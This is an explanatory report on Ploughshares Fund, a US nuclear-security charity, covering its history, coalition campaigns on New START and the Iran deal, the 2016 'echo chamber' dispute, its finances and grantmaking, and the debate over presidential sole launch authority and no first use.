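# Ploughshares Fund: nuclear-security philanthropy and AI in nuclear command and control

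## What is Ploughshares Fund, and who has led it?

Ploughshares Fund is an American charity that gives grants to people and organisations working to reduce the danger from nuclear weapons. The sculptor and activist Sally Lilienthal founded it in San Francisco in 1981, and it now has a second office in Washington. It rebranded as Ploughshares in 2024. Project Ploughshares, in Canada, is a separate organisation. Emma Belcher, a nuclear-policy specialist, has been president of Ploughshares Fund since 2020.

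Ploughshares is a public foundation, which means it raises money from many donors and regrants it. Many other foundations give away part of the income from an endowment provided by one family or company. When Lilienthal died in 2006, one of her grantees explained the difference in the Federation of American Scientists' *Sally Lilienthal, Founder of Ploughshares Fund, Dies*, because some people who had heard of the fund did not realise it had to raise its money every year. The article was wrong to add that the fund had no endowment. Joseph Cirincione, a later president, wrote in Ploughshares' *A Fond Farewell to a Superstar* that the endowment grew from $5 million to $32 million in the fourteen years to 2011. But the fund still depends on its donors, who gave $3.1 million in the year to June 2025, according to Ploughshares' *Steadfast in a Fractured World* (2025).

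Its grantees argue about, among other things, who decides to use nuclear weapons and how. Nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) consists of the sensors, networks, procedures and people through which leaders learn of an attack, decide, and send orders to nuclear forces. In the United States, the president has sole authority, which means that only the president may order the use of nuclear weapons, without needing anyone else's agreement. No first use is a policy of using nuclear weapons only after an opponent has used them. Track II dialogue means unofficial talks between experts from rival countries, who can try out ideas that their governments are not ready to endorse. Track 1.5 talks also include officials.

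### Founding and early grants

Lilienthal was 62 when she invited two acquaintances to her living room to discuss what they might do for the world. They were Lew Butler, a civic leader who had resigned from the Nixon administration over the Vietnam War, and Owen Chamberlain, a notably quiet physicist who had won a Nobel Prize. According to Ploughshares' *Forty-five years of building a safer world* (2026), Chamberlain spoke up to say that nuclear weapons were a far bigger problem than all the others. Butler recalled that the group fell silent, then agreed, and that this was how the foundation began.

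The world then had more than 56,000 nuclear weapons, compared with about 12,000 today. Ploughshares says that within its first year it had 62 donors and awarded $150,000 in grants. That is about $2,400 in grants per donor, which suggests a small group of well-off San Franciscans more than a mass movement.

Much of the early money went to scientists. During the 1980s the fund started and paid for programmes that brought American and Soviet scientists together to work on how to verify a treaty and how to prevent the accidental launch of nuclear-armed missiles, according to Ploughshares' *Our History*. It set up a similar programme in China. Verification mattered politically because opponents of a test ban could dismiss any treaty as unenforceable if neither side could tell whether the other had set off a bomb underground. In an older list of achievements, Ploughshares takes credit for funding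 the American and Soviet scientists who first showed that verifying a test ban was feasible. Of the fund's early work, this probably has the best claim to have changed something, because it produced a result that other people could use.

For its first three decades, the fund also paid for work unrelated to nuclear weapons. It supported the International Campaign to Ban Landmines, which won the 1997 Nobel Peace Prize, as the Associated Press noted in Lilienthal's obituary. In 1997 it also financed an emergency campaign for the Chemical Weapons Convention. The United States then ratified the treaty, but the fund's timeline gives no evidence beyond the order of events that the campaign caused the ratification. The Federation of American Scientists was still using Ploughshares grants for research on biological weapons in 2006. In 1986 a donor, Mickey LeCron Foster, endowed a separate Cowles Fund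 inside the foundation to study the root causes of conflict in regions with nuclear weapons.

In 2009 the fund gave up that breadth to work only on nuclear weapons. The moment looked promising. In 2007 four senior Cold War figures, including former secretaries of state George Shultz and Henry Kissinger, had called in the *Wall Street Journal* for a fundamental change in how people understood nuclear weapons. In 2009 President Obama called for a world without nuclear weapons in a speech in Prague.

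### Cirincione and "impact philanthropy"

By then the fund had new leaders. Butler had chaired the board from 1981 until 2005, when the businessman Roger Hale took over. Naila Bolus, who joined in 1997, ran the staff as executive director and led the organisation through its founder's death. In 2008 she recruited Cirincione, an arms-control analyst, as president. He led the new Washington office, which opened in 2008 according to the fund's timeline but in 2007 according to Ploughshares' *Meet Our New Board Chair*. Fundraising and administration stayed largely in San Francisco. For most of the time since, the fund has had a president for policy and a second executive for the organisation.

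Bolus and Cirincione developed what they called "impact philanthropy" in 2010. Ploughshares chose one policy goal with a decision coming up in Washington, gathered the groups that wanted the same outcome, and led them as a single campaign, whereas a conventional foundation selects proposals, sends the money and waits for a report. In the announcement of Bolus's departure, Hale described the model as providing "both funding and leadership" to grantees. A small foundation cannot outspend anyone, but its grants go further if it can get thirty organisations to make the same argument to the same undecided senators in the same week. The drawback is that the foundation becomes a political actor, and people will judge it as one.

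The first test was New START, the 2010 treaty in which the United States and Russia agreed to cut their deployed strategic weapons. The treaty needed two-thirds of the Senate, and therefore some Republican votes. The Senate approved it that December, in the last days of a lame-duck session. Ploughshares has given different figures for the size of its coalition, with over 50 organisations in the farewell to Bolus and 30 in the older list of achievements.

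Carnegie Corporation also claimed a part in the result. *Grantees' Work Helps Push New START Over the Finish Line* (posted 2015) credits Carnegie's current and past grantees with important roles, based on almost three decades of work on nuclear issues. Some of the groups may well have received money from both foundations. Neither foundation's account can establish how many votes the coordination changed, if any.

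Cirincione took the vote as proof that the method worked. He announced three similar campaigns in Ploughshares' *A New Leader at a Key Moment*, which introduced Philip Yun as Bolus's successor. The campaigns were on Iran's nuclear programme, cutting the nuclear weapons budget, and speeding up reductions in the American and Russian arsenals. Only the first produced another victory on the scale of New START. The budget campaign had not succeeded by 2016, when the fund was still protesting against a plan to spend $1 trillion on new nuclear weapons.

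### The Iran deal campaign

The Iran agreement of July 2015, formally the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action, limited Iran's nuclear programme in return for sanctions relief. Because it was not a treaty, its supporters did not need two-thirds of the Senate, but they had to stop Congress from blocking it. Opponents' attempt to do so failed in September 2015.

Before the agreement was final, Ploughshares described a coalition, built over four years, of dozens of organisations and scores of individuals: nuclear experts, security analysts, grassroots activists and media professionals. By the summer of 2015 its members were meeting weekly in a conference room at the fund's Washington office to plan advertising, letters and petition drives, the *New York Times* reported that August. The largest known payment, $576,500, went to J Street, a liberal Jewish lobbying group, and its education fund, according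 to The Forward's *J Street Scored $576K Grant in White House 'Echo Chamber' Push*. The Forward also reported that the groups had coordinated their strategy since late 2013 and had occasionally consulted the White House.

Samara Dun, then the fund's director of development, later recalled that grantees "work[ed] in unprecedented coordination", each with a specialised role. Mary Lloyd Estrin, who chaired the board from 2013 to 2018, wrote in the annual report that civil society had played an "absolutely critical role" in deciding the outcome. Both women had reason to credit the grantees, since they were responsible for raising the fund's money and accounting for it. President Trump withdrew the United States from the deal during his first term.

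### The dispute over the "echo chamber"

The method drew little attention until May 2016, when the *New York Times Magazine* published *The Aspiring Novelist Who Became Obama's Foreign-Policy Guru*, David Samuels's (2016) profile of Ben Rhodes, the Obama aide who had run the White House's messaging on Iran. Samuels asked him about the arms-control experts who had begun appearing at think tanks and on social media in spring 2015, and whom reporters then used as sources. "We created an echo chamber," Rhodes replied, adding that the experts were saying things that validated what the White House had given them to say. A little later he told Samuels that his team had done "test drives" to learn who could carry its message, and "how to use outside groups like Ploughshares, the Iran Project and whomever else."

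Rhodes made the two remarks in different answers, though other accounts tend to combine them. He named Ploughshares as an outside group that the White House had learned how to use. He did not name it when he said that experts repeated what they had been given, though a reader could fairly suspect that he meant some of its grantees.

Two weeks later an Associated Press (AP) story in the Press Herald reported that Ploughshares had given National Public Radio (NPR) $100,000 in 2015 to help it cover the Iran deal and related issues, and at least $700,000 since 2005. Every description of an NPR grant since 2010 mentioned Iran. The fund had also given money to the Center for Public Integrity and the Nation Institute. The center's chief executive said none of the fund's money was for coverage of the deal. The institute's director said a one-year grant had supported reporting on US-Iran policy under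 strict editorial control. Mike Pompeo, then a Republican congressman and a critic of the agreement, called these links "tremendously troubling" and said NPR had refused to put him on the air.

The fund responded twice. Ploughshares' *Setting the Record Straight* defends the media grants as common practice among foundations and denies that they influence anyone's editorial content. It accuses Samuels of distorting facts and quotations to fit a "fictional narrative". The Forward's commentary *What That Ben Rhodes Profile Really Tells Us About the Iran Deal* reports that critics described Samuels as an outspoken opponent of the talks. Above all, the fund insisted that it was independent, saying it had promoted negotiations with Iran before Obama took office and opposed his administration when it thought him wrong, as on the $1 trillion weapons plan.

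In the second statement, Ploughshares said it was proud to have led the Iran strategy group but had funded only about one-eighth of the members at any point in the previous five years. Ploughshares was replying to a Bloomberg View column by Eli Lake, who had obtained messages from an internal Ploughshares email list. Lake (2016), in *The secret history of the Iran-deal 'echo chamber'*, wrote that the network had begun campaigning for an accord four years before the deal, before real negotiations had started.

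That detail helps the fund more than it hurts it. Cirincione was announcing a campaign on Iran in 2011, and people who wanted a deal then did not get the idea from a White House war room in 2015. The charge that the experts were simply reciting a script therefore looks weak, at least for Ploughshares and its longer-standing partners. The critics did have a case that the public could not see who was paying whom.

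The best evidence on this comes from *Did Ploughshares Grant Skew NPR's Iran Deal Coverage*, a column by NPR's ombudsman that the public station KGOU republished. Her office reviewed 254 broadcast stories about the deal from January 2015 onwards and classed 118 as neutral. In the other 136 it counted 160 people speaking for the deal and 102 against, though it did not measure how long each spoke. She found no sign that NPR had taken money in return for favourable reporting, but many analysts funded by Ploughshares had praised the deal on air without NPR telling listeners about the connection, and on one occasion the guest was Cirincione himself. NPR had told AP that it had no record of Pompeo's requests, but it confirmed to her that it had booked him for an interview and then cancelled. She suggested that NPR consider refusing grants tied so closely to a single contested issue.

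NPR was mostly responsible for that failure, because it was NPR's job to disclose the funding on air, and the fund did publish its grants in its annual reports. But a foundation that funds both advocates and some of the journalists covering them creates a conflict of interest, however the journalists handle it. A foundation that boasts of a critical role in a political victory also can't easily dismiss questions about its methods as a smear.

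### Leadership since 2019

Yun left in the autumn of 2019 to run World Affairs, a San Francisco organisation that hosts foreign-policy discussions, and Ploughshares made its chief fundraiser, Elizabeth Warner, managing director of the San Francisco office. Cirincione retired the following year after twelve years as president. The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Ben Jealous Will Next Lead People for the American Way* (2020) reported that June that Belcher, from the MacArthur Foundation, would succeed him. According to the American Academy of Arts and Sciences, she had spent nearly a decade at MacArthur and had led its grantmaking on nuclear risks, with a budget of nearly $20 million. MacArthur closed that programme in 2023, and Ploughshares under Belcher turned from leading campaigns towards what it calls field building, or supporting the organisations and people in nuclear policy so that they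 can continue their work.

Dun returned as executive director in 2025. She had raised money for the fund from 2006 to 2016, according to Ploughshares' *Staff*, so unlike Belcher, she worked there during its campaigning years. At the end of August 2026, Ploughshares' *Board & Advisors* still listed Belcher as president and Dun as executive director. The chair of the board was Gretchen Hund, a former director of a security research centre at Pacific Northwest National Laboratory.

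Rhodes is also on the board. He joined after leaving the White House in 2017, and his biography on the fund's website lists his work on the Iran agreement among his credentials. His board seat doesn't prove anything about what happened in 2015, but it makes the fund's past insistence on its distance from the Obama White House a little harder to accept without question.

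## How has its strategy changed since MacArthur left, and what can it afford?

In February 2021 the MacArthur Foundation, where Belcher had worked until the previous year, announced it would leave the nuclear field after a final round of grants worth about $30 million. It committed the last of that money in 2022 and closed the programme in 2023. The foundation's *Nuclear Challenges Capstone Evaluation and Learning Synthesis* (2024), however, gives 2024 as the end date.

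Estimates of MacArthur's share of the field's funding run from about a third to nearly 60%. Matthew Bunn, whose Harvard programme got more than half its money from MacArthur, told Bender (2021), for Politico's *‘A big blow’*, that the share was 40 to 55% of non-governmental funding worldwide. Alexandra Toma, who ran a network of foundations called the Peace and Security Funders Group, had its grant records for 2014 to 2020. Her *The Changing Landscape of Nuclear Security Philanthropy* (2022) put the share at about $15 million of $47 million a year, or 32%. *Nuclear Weapons Are an Ever-Present Danger* (2022), an opinion article she co-wrote three months later for The Chronicle of Philanthropy, gave nearly 60%, but only for 2021, when MacArthur was paying out much of its final grant money. A third is the safest figure for a normal year.

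MacArthur left because it expected to miss its goals. In 2015 it had made nuclear weapons one of its "Big Bets", programmes with an ambitious goal and a fixed end date. It wanted stronger nuclear agreements and institutions by 2025, and a negotiated agreement on weapons-usable material by 2030. MacArthur Foundation's *Nuclear Challenges* reports that a 2020 review found grantees had done a lot to reduce nuclear risk, but that neither the foundation's spending nor outside conditions offered a clear path to those goals.

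The Arms Control Association, a Washington group that got a quarter of its $1.6 million budget from MacArthur, asked in *'A Blow' to Efforts to Reduce Nuclear Risks* why the foundation didn't choose a more reachable goal. The association had an obvious interest, but the question was fair, since the review had faulted the goal and not the grantees. Belcher had built the Big Bet "from ideation", according to a Ploughshares profile of her. She then watched her old employer abandon work it considered useful because the work would miss a deadline. That may be one reason she came to prefer a strategy without a deadline.

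MacArthur's exit hurt the groups that Ploughshares supports much more than Ploughshares itself, which lost little money directly. MacArthur Foundation's *Ploughshares Fund* lists five grants from 2018 to 2022, totalling about $1.2 million. One of the last two, $500,000 in 2021, was for finding new partners and emerging experts. The other, $148,734 over two years from 2022, renewed a post that MacArthur had supported since 2018, whose holder tracked grantees' work and helped a small group of nuclear funders plan their grants together. The Hewlett Foundation's earlier departure probably cost Ploughshares more, since Hewlett had given it $3.3 million during a seven-year nuclear programme, according to *The William and Flora Hewlett Foundation’s Nuclear Security Initiative*.

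### From campaigns to field building

Belcher first responded by looking for different donors. In 2021 she told Bender that traditional foundations "might not be the answer" but that entrepreneurs with a technology background might be. That December Ploughshares commissioned a survey of the international nuclear policy community, and the 158 respondents expressed hope, frustration and a wish for the field to adapt. Ploughshares' *Field Building* dates the start of the new strategy to 2022, while the fund's timeline dates it to 2023, presumably because some of the work came before the formal change.

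Ploughshares' *What Is Field Building Anyway* argues that as one funder after another withdrew, organisations competed for the remaining grants and their staff burned out. The field was also hard to enter, had a "history of toxic cultural dynamics", and had little contact with bigger movements such as the climate movement. Belcher thinks that poor collaboration made the shortage of money worse. Ploughshares therefore gives groups flexible funding to keep them going, along with training, facilitation and regular meetings. It hopes that people who already know and trust each other can act together when a political opportunity comes.

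The campaign model, by contrast, started from a decision due in Congress. The best argument for changing it is that its two big victories didn't last. Trump left the Iran deal, and New START expired in February 2026 with no successor under negotiation. If wins are that easy to lose, it makes sense to support the organisations that will have to win them again. MacArthur's programme managers made a similar change as the foundation was leaving the field. *Hard Choices and Inspiring Creativity*, by Chang, Kalionzes and Schlater, describes their final grants as having "less focus on discrete policy outcomes". But field building gives a foundation no equivalent of a Senate vote for judging when it has failed.

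Ploughshares has kept part of the old method. It supports a coalition on Iran, a working group on North Korea and a Stop the New Nuclear Arms Race Roundtable. In the year to June 2025 it made four grants of $5,000 to pay for people's time on the roundtable's core team. It also monitors Aligning Action, an online platform where groups tell each other what they are working on. But the sums are much smaller than in 2015. J Street's grant in fiscal 2025 was $50,000, less than a tenth of what it and its education fund got for the Iran campaign.

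Ploughshares' *What We Fund* divides the grants into four portfolios. Core Support gives flexible money to organisations that work on nuclear dangers every day. Expanding Capacity pays for skills, collaboration and a wider constituency. Urgent Challenges funds work on near-term policy goals, so it most resembles the old campaigns. Bold Experiments funds start-ups and untested ideas.

The Nuclear Futures Fellowship is the most distinctive of the newer programmes. Ploughshares runs it with Horizon 2045, an initiative that grew out of a project MacArthur and Ploughshares had both funded. The first ten fellows attended a three-day symposium in September 2024, where they worked through three scenarios for 2030 with specialists from other fields, according to Ploughshares' *A Look Back on our 2024 Symposium*. They then proposed projects, and Ploughshares gave ten organisations $10,000 each to carry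 them out. A second group followed in 2025. Its projects, listed in Ploughshares' *Our Grantees*, include a nuclear justice centre in Kiribati and work on the use of civilian nuclear plants as weapons in war.

Equity Rises is for people whom nuclear policy has tended to leave out, including people of colour and people with disabilities. It grew out of a Women's Initiative that began in 2017 and made nearly 200 grants totalling nearly $10 million, according to Ploughshares' *Equity Rises*. Its first round gave $1 million to sixteen projects with support from the MacArthur Foundation, whose 2021 grant of $500,000 may have covered half of that. A few grantees told the MacArthur Foundation's evaluators that women and people of colour who had recently joined the field were the first to leave, because of limited funding and poor working conditions. That suggests recruitment won't achieve much unless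 employers can afford to keep people.

### Evidence that field building works

Ploughshares has promised to "rigorously measure quantitative and qualitative metrics", but it hasn't named the metrics. It also hired Bridgespan, a consultancy for non-profits, to assess the field, but its 2025 annual report mentions the work without giving any findings. The numbers it does publish mostly measure activity, which could continue even if the field were getting weaker. Aligning Action has more than 150 registered users from nearly 100 organisations. Ploughshares' website carried forty new pieces by over a dozen authors over most of 2025. In March 2025, it and its partners delivered Annie Jacobsen's book *Nuclear War: A Scenario* to every member of Congress.

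The MacArthur Foundation's evaluators show how a better test might work. They interviewed 68 people over twenty months and judged the field on five things: whether its members see themselves as one field, whether they follow common working standards, how much they know, who leads and supports them, and whether funding and public policy are in their favor. They thought the field produced good research but lacked a shared identity, had been led by the same people for decades, and had not engaged the public in building political power. Ploughshares is trying to fix largely these problems, so repeating the evaluation in a few years could show whether they had eased.

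Even a good result would be hard to credit to Ploughshares, because other funders work in the same field. Better evidence would be whether former fellows still work on nuclear policy after five years, whether core grantees have found other funding, and whether groups can identify joint work they would not have done on their own.

The closest thing to a policy result so far is the 2025 expansion of the Radiation Exposure Compensation Act, which pays people whom American nuclear testing and uranium work made ill. Ploughshares had given the Union of Concerned Scientists $15,000 to bring affected people to Washington, and a working group on the law used Aligning Action. The expansion benefits the people it covers, and the grant was good value if it helped pass the law. But the law compensates for past harm and doesn't make nuclear war less likely.

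### The accounts

Ploughshares has been spending much more than it takes in. The table shows its audited figures, in millions of dollars, for fiscal years ending 30 June.

| | Fiscal 2024 | Fiscal 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Contributions | 2.43 | 3.09 |
| Investment gains | 2.38 | 1.96 |
| Total revenue, including other income | 4.94 | 5.08 |
| Grants | 4.39 | 3.12 |
| Programme work by Ploughshares itself | 3.21 | 2.56 |
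| Administration | 0.74 | 0.77 |
| Fundraising | 1.23 | 1.02 |
| Total spending | 9.57 | 7.47 |
| Shortfall | 4.62 | 2.39 |
| Net assets at year end | 24.01 | 21.62 |

The two shortfalls add up to $7 million, or about a quarter of the net assets Ploughshares must have had in mid-2023. The fund cut spending by $2.1 million in fiscal 2025. About 60% of the cut came from grants, which fell from 46% of spending to 42%. The programme work includes the convening and fellowship that make up field building, so it is not overhead. Still, the new strategy has so far coincided with less money for grantees.

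Contributions rose by more than a quarter but did not cover the $4.35 million that Ploughshares spent on everything other than grants. According to the annual report, foundations usually pay out about 5% of their reserves a year. If Ploughshares had drawn 5% of its net assets, the draw and the year's gifts together would still have fallen slightly short of those costs, leaving nothing for grants.

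Ploughshares acknowledges that it drew more than usual and says this maintained momentum while other funders were pulling back. That is a reasonable use of a reserve, and one stated purpose of the fund's long-term pool is to help it survive external shocks. At the 2025 rate of loss, the $21.6 million in net assets would last about nine years, or about five without investment gains. Donors have restricted the use of $20.1 million of that. Some of those restrictions may be loose, but the remaining $1.5 million would cover only about ten weeks of spending.

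The annual report gives total assets for fiscal 2024 as $37.3 million, but this is almost certainly a misprint, because the liabilities and net assets printed below it add up to $27.3 million. The larger figure would mean that Ploughshares' assets fell by nearly $13 million in a year, but the actual fall was $2.9 million.

### Grantees

In fiscal 2025, Ploughshares made 58 grants to 45 recipients. Half the grants were for $50,000 or less, and ten were for $100,000 or more. The largest, $190,000, went to the International Civil Society Action Network for its work with women's peace groups in South Asia and the Middle East.

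Grants of this size cannot replace what MacArthur gave. Ploughshares gave the Arms Control Association $125,000 for its general work, while MacArthur had been giving it $400,000. Ploughshares also gave $80,000 to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, which had a budget of $2.8 million in 2021. Groups like these would miss the money but could survive without it. A $70,000 grant probably matters more to Nuclear Watch New Mexico, which monitors the state's weapons laboratories.

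Ploughshares tends to keep funding the same grantees, as one would expect from a strategy of sustaining organisations. Of the 45 recipients in fiscal 2025, 35 were still on its website's list in December 2026, including 29 of the 32 that had received a grant of at least $50,000. The list gives no dates, so a few entries may be the fiscal 2025 grants, but many clearly concern events in 2026. Toma warned that funders can keep a favourite grantee on "philanthropic life-support" for years, with enough money to survive but not enough to do its work well. She was referring to sole funders, and Ploughshares is rarely a grantee's only funder. But it spread $3.1 million over 45 recipients, so the risk is hard to dismiss.

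### Longview and the Consortium to Reduce Nuclear Dangers

Nine donors gave Ploughshares $100,000 or more in fiscal 2025. One is listed as "Longview Inc. Ltd", presumably Longview Philanthropy, which also funds work on AI risk. Its nuclear programme has a "particular focus on the AI-nuclear intersection", according to Longview's *Nuclear Weapons Policy Fund*. Carl Robichaud, who leads that programme, gave Ploughshares between $5,000 and $9,999 in his own name, and Belcher attended Longview's summit on nuclear philanthropy in October 2025. The two organisations are clearly on good terms, but the donor list gives no purpose for Longview's gift, so the gift isn't evidence that Longview is paying Ploughshares to work on AI.

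Longview is also the larger funder. In 2022 Toma reported that Longview expected to give about $10 million a year to nuclear security, more than three times what Ploughshares awarded in fiscal 2025. Longview, Founders Pledge and PAX sapiens founded the Consortium to Reduce Nuclear Dangers, which pools money from several funders and invites applications. The Global Challenges Foundation, in Sweden, joined in January 2026, and Carnegie Corporation of New York supports many of the projects. Carnegie's *Consortium to Reduce Nuclear Dangers Announces First Round of Grant Awards* (2026) does not list Ploughshares among the members. Ploughshares could still have contributed to an award, since ten of the twelve also had unnamed "other funders". MacArthur once paid Ploughshares to help nuclear funders plan together, and some of that planning now happens in the consortium, which Ploughshares does not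 appear to have joined.

In its first round, the consortium awarded $5.44 million to twelve projects, an average of about $453,000, compared with about $54,000 for a Ploughshares grant. Its smallest award, $190,000, was the same size as Ploughshares' largest. The consortium received nearly 500 applications and held a second call in May 2026. It mostly funds specific research and dialogue projects, such as a study of how to verify the Outer Space Treaty, whereas Ploughshares also supports lobbying, local watchdogs and organisations' running costs.

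Some groups get money from both Ploughshares and the consortium. New America, a Washington think tank, received $30,000 from Ploughshares in fiscal 2025 to study why people resist warnings of nuclear catastrophe. The consortium then awarded it and two university partners $650,000 to study whether deterrence can recover after it fails. The consortium also gave $450,000 to Search for Common Ground, a peacebuilding organisation whose chief executive, Shamil Idriss, was on Ploughshares' board in 2025.

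## What has it done about launch authority, first use and talks with China?

Ploughshares and its grantees have spent years trying to change the president's sole authority to order a nuclear launch and the launch procedure, which can leave only a few minutes to decide.

### How a president orders a launch

Suppose satellites detect the heat of missiles leaving Russian silos. The missiles would reach the United States in about half an hour, and missiles from a submarine near the coast could arrive in half that time or less. Military crews first have to judge whether the alert is real. War on the Rocks, a defence website, published a fictional scenario in which a sergeant has less than two minutes to evaluate and report an alert, even though he suspects an error by a new algorithm. If the alarm looks genuine, the president joins an emergency conference with the defence secretary, the chairman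 of the Joint Chiefs of Staff and other military advisers, according to the Congressional Research Service (2024).

A military aide who stays close to the president carries a briefcase, the "football", containing a menu of prepared strike plans. The president picks a plan and proves his identity to the Pentagon's command centre with a code from a card known as the "biscuit". The centre then sends a short coded order to the crews. Land-based missiles can leave their silos within minutes, and nobody can call them back.

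*NukeTalk*, the page for Ploughshares' podcast, estimates that the president would have roughly seven minutes to decide whether to launch. The deadline exists because the United States wants the option of firing its land-based missiles before incoming warheads destroy them, a practice called launch on warning. A president could wait, since the submarines at sea would survive and could retaliate.

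Under sole authority, the president's advisers can argue against a launch but cannot veto it. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2020) reports that General John Hyten, who led Strategic Command, said in 2016 that his job was to give advice and that the authority to order a launch was the president's.

The president has the same power when nobody has attacked, but without the seven-minute deadline. Inkstick's *Presidents Do Have Limits on Nuclear Use But Need More* argues that the Pentagon would not simply carry out an unexpected order, because military leaders would have time to check that it was legal and discuss alternatives. This is only partly reassuring because, as the article adds, a legal attack can still be unwise. Ploughshares gave Inkstick, an online magazine, $125,000 in fiscal 2025.

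The president's sole authority to order a nuclear strike began as a way to keep the military from making that decision itself. In 1948 the National Security Council adopted NSC-30, a paper that left the decision to use atomic weapons to "the Chief Executive", according to the Federation of American Scientists' *All the King's Weapons*. Later reforms were also meant to stop rogue commanders and accidents, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Who Can Start Nuclear War*, whereas today's reformers mostly want to prevent an unwise first strike by the president.

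The two research organisations disagree about where the power comes from. The federation traces it largely to policy tradition, while the Congressional Research Service calls it inherent in the president's role as commander in chief. The difference matters for reform because Congress can change a tradition more easily than it can limit a constitutional power.

### The argument of *The Button*

William Perry, a defence secretary under President Clinton, and Tom Collina, then Ploughshares' policy director, argue in their book *The Button* (2020) that the United States has prepared for the wrong war. Its forces and procedures assume a surprise attack from Moscow, which they consider unlikely because enough American weapons would survive to retaliate. They worry more about blundering into war through a false alarm, a misjudgement in a crisis, a cyberattack or an order from an unstable president.

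Perry had experienced a false alarm himself as a senior Pentagon official in the Carter administration. A watch officer phoned him one night to say that his computers showed 200 missiles flying from the Soviet Union towards the United States. The officer had already concluded that it was an error and wanted help finding the cause. Perry feared that another officer, or a president woken during a crisis, might have believed the warning.

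The book's main proposals follow from this. The president should no longer be able to start a nuclear war alone, and the United States should stop planning to launch on warning. It should also retire its land-based missiles, because their vulnerability creates the pressure to launch quickly, and promise never to use nuclear weapons first. Perry and Collina argue that a first strike on Russia or China would invite a devastating reply, so threatening one adds little to deterrence. The threat also gives a frightened opponent a reason to fire early.

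The proposals work better together than separately, because giving up launch on warning would give a U.S. president time to consult other people before retaliating. If the United States kept launch on warning, the president and a second or third decision-maker would all have to decide within the seven minutes.

### The case for the current policy

Defenders of sole authority argue that deterrence depends on a prompt response, because a rival has to believe that American forces will retaliate as soon as the president gives a legal order. If the president first had to reach two other officials, an attacker might hope to kill or isolate one of them. *Sole Authority and Nuclear Launch Decisions*, a podcast episode from the National Institute for Deterrence Studies, raises the concern that recent bills could slow a launch. Its notes recommend an article called "America Needs a Dead Hand More than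 Ever". "Dead Hand" was the Soviet system for retaliating even if an attack had killed the leadership.

This is a serious objection to some reforms. The Union of Concerned Scientists, a Ploughshares grantee, wants at least two other officials to approve any use of nuclear weapons, including retaliation. Lisbeth Gronlund, who helped write that proposal, was still asking for a change years later. In *Memorandum for the President* (Gronlund 2025), she told Donald Trump three days before his second inauguration that the decision was too momentous for any one person. Her plan would need the other officials to be reachable at all times, with secure communications and enough training to be useful within minutes. A government could probably arrange that, but doing so would add people and equipment that could fail.

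The need for speed is a much weaker argument for letting a president strike first without anyone's consent. Defenders of that option mainly point to allies. The United States has promised to defend its NATO partners, Japan and South Korea, and some of them want potential attackers to fear a nuclear response even to a conventional or biological attack. Defenders say that if Washington ruled out such a response, allies might lose confidence and build their own bombs. President Obama considered a no-first-use policy in 2016 but dropped it after cabinet members and allies objected.

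Ploughshares presented the opposite view on its podcast in August 2021, when Gregory Kulacki of the Union of Concerned Scientists and Miyako Kurosaki, a researcher in Hiroshima, discussed a report arguing that Japan was no obstacle to no first use. South Korea is a harder case, because its president said in early 2023 that the country might consider its own nuclear arsenal while the United States still reserved the right to strike first. This could mean that the first-use threat doesn't reassure allies much, or that removing it would make a nervous ally more nervous. The second reading seems more plausible for South Korea, which borders a nuclear-armed enemy.

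Defenders can also point out that practically every nuclear-armed state, like the United States, leaves the decision to a single leader, according to the Nautilus Institute's *NC3 Decision Making*. But no state has ever had to decide in minutes whether to answer a real nuclear attack, so the arrangement's popularity is not much evidence that it is safe.

### The 2017 petition and the Markey-Lieu bill

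Ploughshares' grantees again worked as a coalition when they took the issue to Congress in Trump's first year in office. A photograph on the fund's anniversary page shows campaigners and members of Congress in a Senate hearing room, holding red buttons behind boxes of petitions with nearly half a million signatures. The caption names nine grantees, including the Arms Control Association, Global Zero and Physicians for Social Responsibility.

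The petition supported a bill by Senator Edward Markey and Representative Ted Lieu, both Democrats, that would have barred a president from carrying out a first nuclear strike unless Congress had declared war and expressly authorised the strike. The bill did not restrict retaliation, so the argument about speed hardly applied. A brief by CSIS, a Washington think tank, describes this provision but calls it the "No First Use Act". That is a different bill, by Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Adam Smith, which would have made no first use American policy. Ploughshares' caption also blurs the distinction by calling the petition a campaign "to support No First Use", although the Markey-Lieu bill would have allowed first use with Congress's consent.

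In November 2017 the Senate Foreign Relations Committee held a hearing on the president's authority to use nuclear weapons, the first by a congressional committee in about 40 years. The same day, the Federation of American Scientists' *President's Power to Use Nuclear Weapons, & More from CRS* drew attention to research for Congress that described Congress's power to limit the president as unresolved. Trump's threats against North Korea that summer helped bring about the hearing, and the campaign may have too. Markey and Lieu reintroduced their bill in later sessions, but Congress has never passed it.

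Joe Biden's election didn't change US policy either. As a candidate, he had said that nuclear weapons should serve only to deter nuclear attack and, if necessary, to retaliate. But his 2022 review of nuclear policy rejected both that position and no first use as too risky for the time being, and in 2024 his Defense Department reaffirmed the president's sole authority to order a launch. In 2026 the president still has that authority, and the United States still reserves the right to use nuclear weapons first.

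By then Ploughshares had moved on to other priorities. Its description of its funding areas after Russia's invasion of Ukraine lists goals such as cancelling unnecessary weapons and keeping arms control politically possible, but doesn't mention sole authority or no first use. Ploughshares did make one grant directly on the subject, to the Federation of American Scientists for Matt Korda and Mackenzie Knight's research and education on "potential alternatives to current US nuclear launch authority policy". Ploughshares' list gives no date or amount for the grant, though the projects listed around it suggest 2023 or 2024.

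*All the King's Weapons* (Knight-Boyle 2025) covers the same subject and was published under the researcher's present surname, so the grant probably helped produce it. She has also done the public education that the grant described, warning students at Georgetown University about the president's power to bypass Congress (The Hoya, *Nuclear Research Associate Cautions Against Sole Presidential Authority*). A well-researched set of alternatives could be useful if a president or Congress decides to act, but it puts much less pressure on them than half a million signatures, which weren't enough either.

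### From *Press the Button* to NukeTalk

Ploughshares also makes its case directly to the public. Its podcast, *Press the Button*, began with a trailer on 11 April 2019 and a full episode five days later, according to Ploughshares' *NukeTalk* (2019). Cirincione hosted it, and his first guest was Carol Cohn, who studies gender and security. Michelle Dover of Ploughshares later joined as co-host, and Collina replaced Cirincione when he left in June 2020. New episodes came out every Tuesday, with an interview and a news segment that ran seven minutes to match the time a president would have to decide whether to launch nuclear weapons.

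Most guests were analysts and campaigners, many from Ploughshares grantees. Others were Democratic members of Congress, former officials and journalists. Launch authority came up often. Perry and Collina discussed their book in 2020, and Gronlund explained the dangers of sole authority in early 2021. That August, the nuclear historian Stephen Schwartz considered what might have happened if the Capitol rioters had captured the vice-president's nuclear football on 6 January. Few guests seem to have defended the existing policy, so listeners would have learned the reformers' arguments better than the replies to them.

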